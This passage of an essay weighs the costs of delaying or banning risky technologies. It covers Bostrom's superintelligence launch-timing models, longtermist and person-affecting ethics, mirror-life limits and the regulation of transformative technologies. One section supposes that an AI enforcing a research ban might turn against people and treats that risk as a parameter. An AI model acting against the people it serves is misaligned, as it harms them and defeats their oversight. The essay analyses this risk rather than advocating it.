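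As with Murphy and Topel's totals, values based on small risks are less reliable for large ones. With v at 6, multiplying the risk by the value of a life implies that people would give up 6 per cent of their consumption for ever to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. This is close to the exact answer, which is 5.7 per cent with γ at 2. For a 33 per cent risk, the same method gives 198 per cent, which is impossible, while the exact answer is 66 per cent.

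### Waiting for a safer version

Even if a risk is low enough to accept, waiting may be better if researchers can use the time to make the technology safer. In Jones's second model with γ at 2, a one-time risk of 2 per cent is below the acceptable limit of 4.9 per cent, but waiting a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to about 1.84 per cent. If the technology would also halve mortality, people would die during the delay whom it would have saved, so the risk would have to fall further, to about 1.38 per cent, to justify waiting.

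How quickly safety research would lower the risk is probably the least certain number in these calculations. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates the best delay for people alive today and finds that both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour an early launch. If progress is fast, a short wait removes most of the danger, and if it is very slow, people die of ordinary causes while the danger hardly changes. The longest delays make sense when progress is fairly slow but each extra year still lowers the risk. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety barely improves, the best choice in Bostrom's model is never to launch.

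## Whose losses count: people alive now or future generations too?

Bostrom's paper on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) counts only the losses of people alive today. His 2003 calculation counted those of everyone who might ever live. The two reach almost opposite conclusions about delay, mainly because of this difference.

### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom's 2003 argument starts with the lives lost if space is settled later than necessary, since stars with nobody around them waste energy that could have supported people. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay prevents more than ten trillion lives. Including minds that run on computers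 raises the figure to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to support the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a century's delay loses only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years and every year is worth the same, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years (0.01 × 1 billion). Bostrom's own figure is over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year halt to all progress is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

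The argument supports safety rather than delay, and halting progress can make people less safe. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, freezing technology for ten years lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points. By Bostrom's reasoning, that loss is as bad as about six million years of delay.

His argument helped found longtermism, the view that effects on the far future, including on people not yet born, are a leading moral concern today.

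### If only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the lives that never begin are not a further loss. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take about forty years of life from each of six billion people. He thought this loss was similar in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

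He added that speed would matter much more on this view if some people alive today could live long enough to enjoy very advanced technology. If a treatment for ageing arrived fifty years late, for example, a person of 60 would probably lose the whole benefit, even though a longtermist would count the delay as almost no loss.

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom puts numbers on this. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, so the average person would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

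(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, it would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. By the same formula, a cure for cancer that added three years would justify a risk of up to 7 per cent, and slowing ageing enough to add one year would justify up to 2.4 per cent.

The limit also depends on age. To gain twenty more years of life, an 80-year-old with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 71 per cent (1 − 8/28), while a 20-year-old with sixty years left should accept at most 25 per cent. Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people should.

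### How long to wait

In Bostrom's model, about 2.5 per cent of people die in each year spent waiting for a safer system, and they miss the long life that success would have brought. Rearranging the formulas in his appendix gives a simple rule. People should launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r + ρ)

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, and ρ is the discount rate on future years of life.

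If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105. Without discounting, people should launch when the risk falls to about 19 per cent. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, they should wait until it falls to 15 per cent. Discounting matters most when safety research does not reduce the risk. A 3 per cent rate then lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 44 per cent, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future.

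The table shows Bostrom's best delays for two levels of initial risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | 50% risk, no discounting | 50% risk, 3% discounting | 80% risk, no discounting | 80% risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Never |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 612 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | 14 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 11 years | 14 years | 16 years |
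| 50% | 4 years | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |

Better health or greater wealth after the launch would favour launching sooner. If life afterwards were twice as good, the 44 per cent limit would rise to 72 per cent. When the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life soon.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system. In one of his scenarios, the system would be ready in 20 years and the risk today is 20 per cent. If developers could build it sooner, the best course in the model would be to build it as fast as possible and then pause for about 1.3 years before launch. He also warns that attempts to impose a pause could shift the work to less careful developers or lead to a permanent ban. He says that his models alone do not support any particular policy.

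Other ways of prolonging life would justify a longer wait. In another scenario, where the system is ready now and the risk is 80 per cent, the best pause is 6.3 years. It rises to 18 years if ordinary death rates have already fallen to the level superintelligence would bring. A ban on dangerous AI would therefore do less harm to people alive today if it allowed medical research to continue.

### What the calculation leaves out

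One reader pointed out in an online discussion that the same calculation would justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology continue, even if the expected results are the same. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes, even when everyone had the same chance.

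These replies don't fully answer the objection. A company that launches a dangerous system is also doing something to other people, so it can't easily claim it merely let technology continue. The reader also noted that the plan is better in one way than a 97 per cent risk to everybody, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore think the gamble is worse than the plan, which almost everyone would reject.

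Most people care about what happens after their deaths, particularly to their children. Bostrom argues that concern for family roughly cancels out, since concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours speed. He agrees that people may also want the world not to end, but leaves that for a separate analysis.

That wish could change the answer a good deal. The reader who made the 97 per cent objection also considered people giving up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. By Bostrom's formula, people who care only about their own years of life should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32 per cent. People willing to give up the tenth could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16 per cent.

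In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects more broadly that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future people and also most of what living people want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He suspects that Bostrom's caveats let him disown conclusions that politicians may still act on.

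Bostrom replied to similar complaints that working out the consequences of a choice is separate from deciding who should make it. That is a fair reply about consent, but the criticism about preferences is harder to answer. If people value their remaining forty years far more than the centuries that might follow, a model that adds up years will overstate the risk they would accept. Bostrom also tests a version in which extra years gradually lose value, and finds somewhat longer delays. But he takes the strength of this effect from research on ordinary health choices, which can't provide much evidence about how people would value lives of 1,400 years.

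### A year of ordinary science

The same formula gives a rough limit for science in general. On Clancy's figures, a year of science eventually adds about 0.19 years to life expectancy. If everyone alive today received that gain, it would justify a risk of

1 − 40/40.19

or about 0.5 per cent.

But few of them would receive it, because the benefits take about 74 years to reach the average person. The world's median age is a little over 30, so at least half of the people alive today would be over 100 by then. If one person in ten lived to benefit, and each gained the full 0.19 years, the acceptable risk would fall to about 0.05 per cent. Even this is too high, since those people would be old and have fewer years in which to benefit.

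In Clancy's model, an extra year of science adds a year of danger. With extinction included, the experts' forecasts imply about a 0.06 per cent chance of dying in that year, slightly above the limit of 0.05 per cent. The superforecasters' figure is about 0.002 per cent, far below the limit. This rough comparison leaves out higher incomes and any defences that science provides, both of which would raise the limit.

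Income gains would probably help people alive now more than the health figures suggest, because some of those gains arrive sooner. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the permanent loss of 1.8 per cent of income in Jones and Summers is worth 90 per cent of one year's income. If 2.5 per cent of people now alive die each year, their share of the loss is worth 0.018/(0.02 + 0.025), or 40 per cent of a year's income, and the rest, more than half, falls on people not yet born.

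### People who would not otherwise exist

Under a strict person-affecting view, most of that second half does not count, because of the non-identity problem. A ban on research changes which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they have children. Even a small change in the time of conception produces a different child. Two centuries later, almost everyone alive owes their existence to the ban, so it has not made them worse off, even if they are much poorer than the people who would have lived in their place.

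It seems wrong to ignore such a loss. *Against person-affecting views* (2009) describes an even more extreme case, in which everyone alive becomes sterile. People are unhappy about it but live out their lives, and then humanity dies out. A person-affecting view can count their unhappiness, but not the absence of everyone who would have come after them.

People disagree about how bad that absence is. When the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people about human extinction in plain terms, most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left some survivors. More people judged it uniquely bad when the researchers described how good the future could be.

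There are also good reasons to resist a duty to create people. If we don't create a happy person, nobody is worse off. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley discusses the principle that, all else being equal, we may create people with good lives but don't have to. But future lives could contain everything that makes our own lives valuable, such as love and knowledge.

A common defence of the principle is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and that existing cannot be better or worse for a person than never existing. These two claims imply that creating happy people is not good. But *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* points out that they also imply that creating miserable people is not bad, and that creating barely happy people is no worse than creating different, very happy ones. Most people would find both conclusions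 hard to accept.

Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, explains why philosophers were drawn to person-affecting views anyway. If more happy people always make the world better, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and person-affecting views seemed to avoid it.

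### When does faster progress have lasting value?

People who count future generations equally cannot assume that faster progress benefits those generations. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord imagines a curve of the quality of life over time that rises as humanity advances, and treats the area under it as the value of the whole future. Bringing all progress forward by a year moves the curve one year to the left. The effect on total value depends on what happens at the end of the curve.

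A pause in progress delays later improvements, and its effect on total value depends on whether it also delays humanity's end. Suppose humanity has five years left, with qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15, and a pause repeats the first year. If an asteroid ends everything on a fixed date, people live through 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and miss the best year, so the total falls to 11. If humanity instead destroys itself with a technology it discovers in the fifth year, the pause postpones that discovery too, so people live through 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total rises to 16.

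If humanity will end at a fixed date, advancing progress by a year is worth the difference between a year at the final quality of life and a year at today's. If advancing progress also brings that date forward by a year, humanity loses a year at today's quality. The gain in the first case can be much larger than the loss in the second, so advancing progress may have positive expected value even if the date probably moves. Ord calculates that if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10 per cent chance that the date is fixed is enough.

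Humanity could end through an event whose timing doesn't depend on progress, such as the sun burning out or a supervolcano erupting, or through one that faster progress could bring sooner, such as nuclear war or exhausted resources. Ord argues that economists have overlooked the problem because they often assume an endless future or discount distant losses, but he does not conclude that progress is bad. Discounting can make progress look good even when it brings the end closer, but only because discounting gives little weight to the people who would lose the last years.

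*Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* cites Aschenbrenner's argument that growth could shorten a dangerous period. Ord accepts that progress might protect humanity in this way, but replies that this would be a different case for progress, based on a longer future instead of a better one. He also doubts this case, because natural dangers are small and progress has introduced larger ones.

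Whether faster progress changes when humanity ends hardly matters for people alive today, unless that end is close. A person-affecting view can therefore support faster progress where longtermism gives no clear answer.

### Very small probabilities

Under longtermism, a tiny change in existential risk can also outweigh almost any loss today. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This implies a future of at least 10¹⁶ lives. Other estimates go much higher. According to *It's Good To Create Happy People*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill calculated that each dollar spent on reducing existential risk adds ten billion people to the expected future population.

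With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a ban that delayed medicines and led to a million deaths would be worth having if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 10 billion. But a ban could just as easily raise the risk by that much, for instance by delaying a vaccine or making countries distrust each other, and then by the same reasoning it would not be worth having. Nobody can measure such a small change, so the answer would depend on a guess, while the million deaths would be fairly certain.

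This objection is much weaker when the risk is large. The experts in Clancy's study put the yearly chance of extinction from engineered pandemics at 1 in 4,375, which is high enough to worry people who care only about the next few generations. A longtermist could also refuse to act on extremely small probabilities, but any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, and small risks ignored one at a time could add up to a large one.

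### Between the two views

For a system with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's model recommends waiting about nine years. Someone who gives equal weight to every year of a billion-year future would wait until another year of delay reduced the risk by less than one in a billion, which would take about 170 years if nothing else went wrong. Few people are likely to be happy with either answer, and there are several positions between them.

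One position is to care how well off future people are, but not whether they exist. On this view, slower science harms later generations by leaving them poorer and less healthy, whoever they turn out to be. A catastrophe matters because of the people it kills, and preventing later generations from existing does not make it worse. Clancy's calculation without the extra term for extinction roughly fits this position, and it found that the benefits of science outweighed the dangers on both groups' forecasts. This position is therefore more favourable to research than either longtermism or a strict person-affecting view.

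However, defenders of this position have to say that some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other, which makes it hard to weigh extinction against other losses. The position holds that creating a very happy person is neither better nor worse than creating nobody, and that the same is true of creating a different, barely happy person. If each were exactly as good as creating nobody, they would be as good as each other, but creating the very happy person is better.

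In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a person-affecting view about which acts are permissible. He asks whether a particular person could object to an act out of self-interest. A drowning stranger could object if you failed to help, but a happy person you never created could not. Someone could accept this and still think a world with more happy people is better. Governments might then have strong reasons to prevent extinction without any duty to sacrifice living people to do so.

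Bostrom does not claim that the view in his 2026 paper is correct. He suggests that it could be represented in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how plausible it seems. Longtermists might care most about large risks, and members representing existing people might care most about medicine. They could agree to restrict a few very dangerous lines of research while speeding up treatments for the old and sick. The parliament would be less likely to delay every treatment by decades for a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, unless longtermists held nearly all the seats.

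## How should the losses be set against lower risk when judging a ban?

Members of Bostrom's imagined parliament would still have to decide which lines of research to restrict. They could compare what each ban would lose with the disasters it might prevent. A ban is worthwhile if

Δp × V > s × T × B

Here Δp is the fall in the chance of a disaster, and V is the value of what the disaster would destroy. On the other side, s is the share of all progress that the ban stops, T is the number of years it lasts, and B is the value of one year of all progress. If the ban also delays a vaccine or another defence, the extra danger reduces Δp.

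### Three bans compared

We can measure both B and V in years of present consumption, discounting wellbeing at 2 per cent a year. A permanent loss of 1.8 per cent of income is then equivalent to losing 0.9 years of consumption. Including health gains raises the total to about 1.8 years using Nordhaus's estimate and somewhat less using Jones and Klenow's, so 1.5 years is a reasonable value for B.

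If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, extinction would destroy 6/0.02, or 300, years of consumption per person, including the value to later generations discounted at the same 2% rate. Stopping all progress for one year would lose 1.5 years of consumption per person, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1.5/300, or half a percentage point.

The table assumes that one technology provides a thousandth of all progress and one field a twentieth. Both shares are invented. The table treats a permanent ban as lasting 50 years, because discounting shrinks the later losses.

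| What the ban stops | Loss over 10 years, in consumption | Break-even fall in extinction risk | Loss if permanent | Break-even fall if permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One technology | 5.5 days | 1 in 20,000 | 27 days | 1 in 4,000 |
| One field | 9 months | 1 in 400 | 3.75 years | 1 in 80 |
| All research | 15 years | 1 in 20 | 75 years | 1 in 4 |

The experts' figures in Clancy's study imply an extinction risk from engineered pandemics of about 1 in 440 over ten years. At that level of risk, a ten-year ban on a whole field would almost break even if it removed all of the risk. The superforecasters' figures imply a risk of 1 in 62,500 over the same period, which is too small to justify even the ban on one technology.

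Jones values a person's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, so for a disaster that killed one person in ten, V would be 18 instead of the 300 used for extinction. To be worthwhile, a ten-year halt to all research would then have to lower the chance of the disaster by 83 percentage points. Someone who gives future generations full weight would use a much larger V for extinction and could accept almost any ban that made it less likely.

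### Why a broad ban can lose more than its share

The test assumes that stopping twice as much research loses twice as much progress, but a ban on one field can also hold back others that depend on it. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* illustrates this dependence by comparing inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where elastic bands join some of the balls so that pulling one out drags others along.

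Suppose every advance needs two ingredients from other research. If each ingredient has only one source, a ban that stops a share s of research at random prevents 1 − (1 − s)² of advances. If each ingredient has two possible sources, the ban must stop both to remove that ingredient, so it prevents only 1 − (1 − s²)² of advances.

| Share of research stopped | Advances lost, one source for each ingredient | Advances lost, two sources for each ingredient |
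|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 2% |
| 25% | 44% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 44% |
| 80% | 96% | 87% |

When scientists have two sources for what they need, a ban on a tenth of research loses very little because they can usually turn to the other source. Banning half of research is five times as broad but loses 22 times as many advances. These figures assume that the banned fields are chosen at random, which isn't how a regulator chooses them. A ban on something as widely used as computing would do much more damage than this model suggests, and a ban on a technology with a good substitute might do almost none.

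### Mirror life

The proposed limits on mirror life are an example of a narrow ban. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while natural sugars are right-handed. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror proteins and long mirror versions of DNA, but nobody has made a mirror organism. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says the ability to make one is probably at least a decade away.

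In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems and the natural predators of bacteria might fail to recognise them, so they could cause deadly infections and spread through the environment. Most antibiotics would not work against them. WHO thinks scientists might be able to develop new treatments for people, but probably could not protect every species at risk.

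Little would apparently be lost by banning mirror bacteria. According to WHO, their main possible use is to manufacture mirror molecules, which make promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But chemists could probably make enough of these molecules without bacteria. In *Risks of mirror bacteria*, scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), an American research institute, say they can think of no beneficial application. Rigouts and Becker's *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (2026) is more hopeful and mentions stable medicines, long-term data storage and new methods of bioengineering. However, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists medicines and data storage among the uses of mirror molecules, which a ban on organisms would still allow.

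Mirror organisms could also have benefits that nobody has thought of. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of the scientists who called for the ban acknowledge that many past breakthroughs in their field were unforeseen and depended on free research. Suppose mirror organisms would have provided a ten-thousandth of all progress, and chemical methods would replace nine-tenths of that. A permanent ban would then make up for the remaining loss if it lowered the risk of extinction by only 1 in 400,000.

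Scientists disagree more about how far the limits should reach. At a National Academies workshop in September 2025, one participant suggested forbidding mirror ribosomes, which would build mirror proteins, because they might lead to a system that can copy itself. Others noted how little evidence there is about the threat, or thought that natural barriers might prevent a mirror organism. A RAND scientist argues in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that legitimate laboratories must stop far enough short of a mirror organism that malicious groups could not complete the work, and accepts that this may block useful applications.

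If the wider limits permanently stopped a thousandth of all progress, with no substitutes, the break-even fall in risk would be a hundred times larger, at 1 in 4,000. The limits could still be worthwhile. If there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody would otherwise create mirror bacteria, and a 1 per cent chance that the bacteria would then kill everyone, the limits would remove a risk of up to 1 in 1,000.

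In 2026 the restraint is still largely voluntary. Scientists writing for Think Global Health know of nobody who is still trying to create mirror life. The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not pay for such work, according to ECOticias. It also reports that in March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum. The board recommends in its brief, *Mirror Life*, that the forum agree on red lines before mirror life becomes feasible.

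Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend that the United States start work on laws and treaties now and cooperate with China. They argue that waiting for signs of danger would not work, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

### Waiting to learn

For other technologies, people can learn about the danger before they commit themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. If the harm appears, some industries will be unable to switch back. When both technologies suit an industry equally well, it should adopt the new one only if

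N − O > μ × λ × η × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1) × N/(ρ − g₁)]

The left side is this year's gain, where N and O are yearly output with the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss. The new technology is harmful with probability μ, and if it is, the harm appears at a yearly rate of λ. With probability η, the industry cannot switch back, in which case it permanently loses the old technology's output and suffers damage of δ times the new technology's output. The old and new technologies grow at rates g₀ and g₁, and ρ is the discount rate.

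In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, and the harm would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of industries could not switch back. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the new one at 2.6 per cent. If no harm appears, the chance that the technology is harmful, μ, falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40.

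In an industry where the damage would be three times output, switching after 20 years would gain 13 per cent of the old technology's yearly output but carry an expected loss of 44 per cent, so the industry should wait. After 40 years, the gain is 27 per cent and the expected loss is 19 per cent. Full adoption across all industries takes about 40 years.

If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the technology more useful, but in this model it also makes the damage grow faster. With faster growth, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. Faster growth therefore favours later adoption, unless the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, in which case it favours earlier adoption.

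The delays are long partly because the model assumes that the harm appears at the same rate whether or not anybody uses the technology, which makes waiting very informative. In reality, people may have to use the technology to find out what goes wrong, in which case they would learn very little under a complete ban. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that early use in a few industries could be a worthwhile experiment. They also show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-risk industries go ahead while keeping the technology out of high-risk ones until a set date. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proposes a tax on risky research with a strict limit on experimentation, for regulators who don't know how developers will learn about the risks.

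### Bans that nobody can lift

In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, a permanent ban is never the best policy, because every industry should eventually adopt the technology as long as no harm appears. A government that waits for evidence therefore also needs to be able to permit adoption when the evidence is favorable.

Suppose a ban stops one field, and there is an 80 per cent chance that ten years of study will show the field to be safe. If the government will lift the ban once the field is shown to be safe, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 3.75, or 1.35 years of consumption. If nobody can lift the ban, the loss is 3.75 years, and the extra years of the ban protect nobody if the field is safe.

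Some effects of a rule may remain after it is lifted, as happened with the wartime secrecy orders. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating AI, warns that governments that act too early may lock in badly designed rules, while those that act too late may lose the chance to regulate at all. An expiry date reduces the danger of locking in a bad ban, because its supporters have to justify renewing it. For mirror life, acting too late seems worse than acting too early, because a government could later allow the research but could not recall an organism that had spread.

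### The cost of enforcement

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and worries about a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually make devastation, which he counts as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, extremely likely unless governments become much better at stopping individuals from causing mass destruction and at cooperating with one another. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

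He rejects a halt to all technological development as unrealistic, and thinks it would lose so much that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support giving up a few especially dangerous lines of work. One is using lasers to enrich uranium, where slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for easier access to nuclear weapons.

Bostrom also considers policing people's actions while letting research continue. In the most extreme version, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers decide how to respond. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and could pay for itself by reducing crime.

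If such surveillance didn't pay for itself, spending 1 per cent of consumption on it for ever would be a loss equal to half a year of consumption, nearly seven times the loss from permanently banning one technology in the earlier table. The political dangers may be worse than the expense. Bostrom notes that the surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control everybody's life, and that a world government taken over by a bad ideology might never allow alternatives. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance, according to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

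### A ban enforced by a very capable AI

An AI much more capable than the one Bostrom describes might enforce a ban for centuries. If an ordinary ban has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it counts as 1/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 14 years. A ban that never collapses counts as 50 years, so it causes about three and a half times as much loss. If the danger stays the same every year, the protection grows by the same factor. But if better defences would end the danger after 30 years, enforcing the ban beyond then only adds to the loss.

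The AI might also replace some of the lost research, for instance by finding safer ways to make the same drugs. It might be able to check individual experiments too, so that regulators would not have to ban a whole field. Against these advantages stands the chance that the regime itself goes permanently wrong, because the AI turns against people or because a small group uses it to stay in power. The test then becomes

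(Δp − k) × V > s × (1 − f) × T × B + M

Here k is the chance that the regime causes a disaster as bad as extinction, f is the share of the lost progress that the AI replaces, and M is the cost of running the regime.

Suppose the AI permanently bans one field but replaces four-fifths of the lost progress. The loss from the ban falls from 3.75 to 0.75 years of consumption, and surveillance adds half a year. If k is 1 per cent, the danger from the regime itself adds 3 years, more than the other two losses combined. To make up for all three, the ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.25 points for a ban without the replacement progress, surveillance or added danger. Nobody knows what k would be, but it could easily matter more than the lost research.

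### Slowing frontier AI

Some people want to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites two proposals from 2026 for controlling its pace, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the AI Futures Project's *How to Pace the US Frontier*. If AI made biology advance about ten times as fast, as Amodei has predicted, delaying that AI by a year would leave medicine about nine years' worth of ordinary progress behind for as long as the acceleration lasted.

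How much a delay must lower risk to be justified depends on the benefits the AI would bring. In the examples from Jones's model, lowering the risk by less than one percentage point was enough to justify a one-year delay. In Bostrom's model, people alive today lose much more from a delay, because success would give them such long lives. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, a one-year delay has to lower it by about 2.2 percentage points, and a two-year delay by about 4.5.
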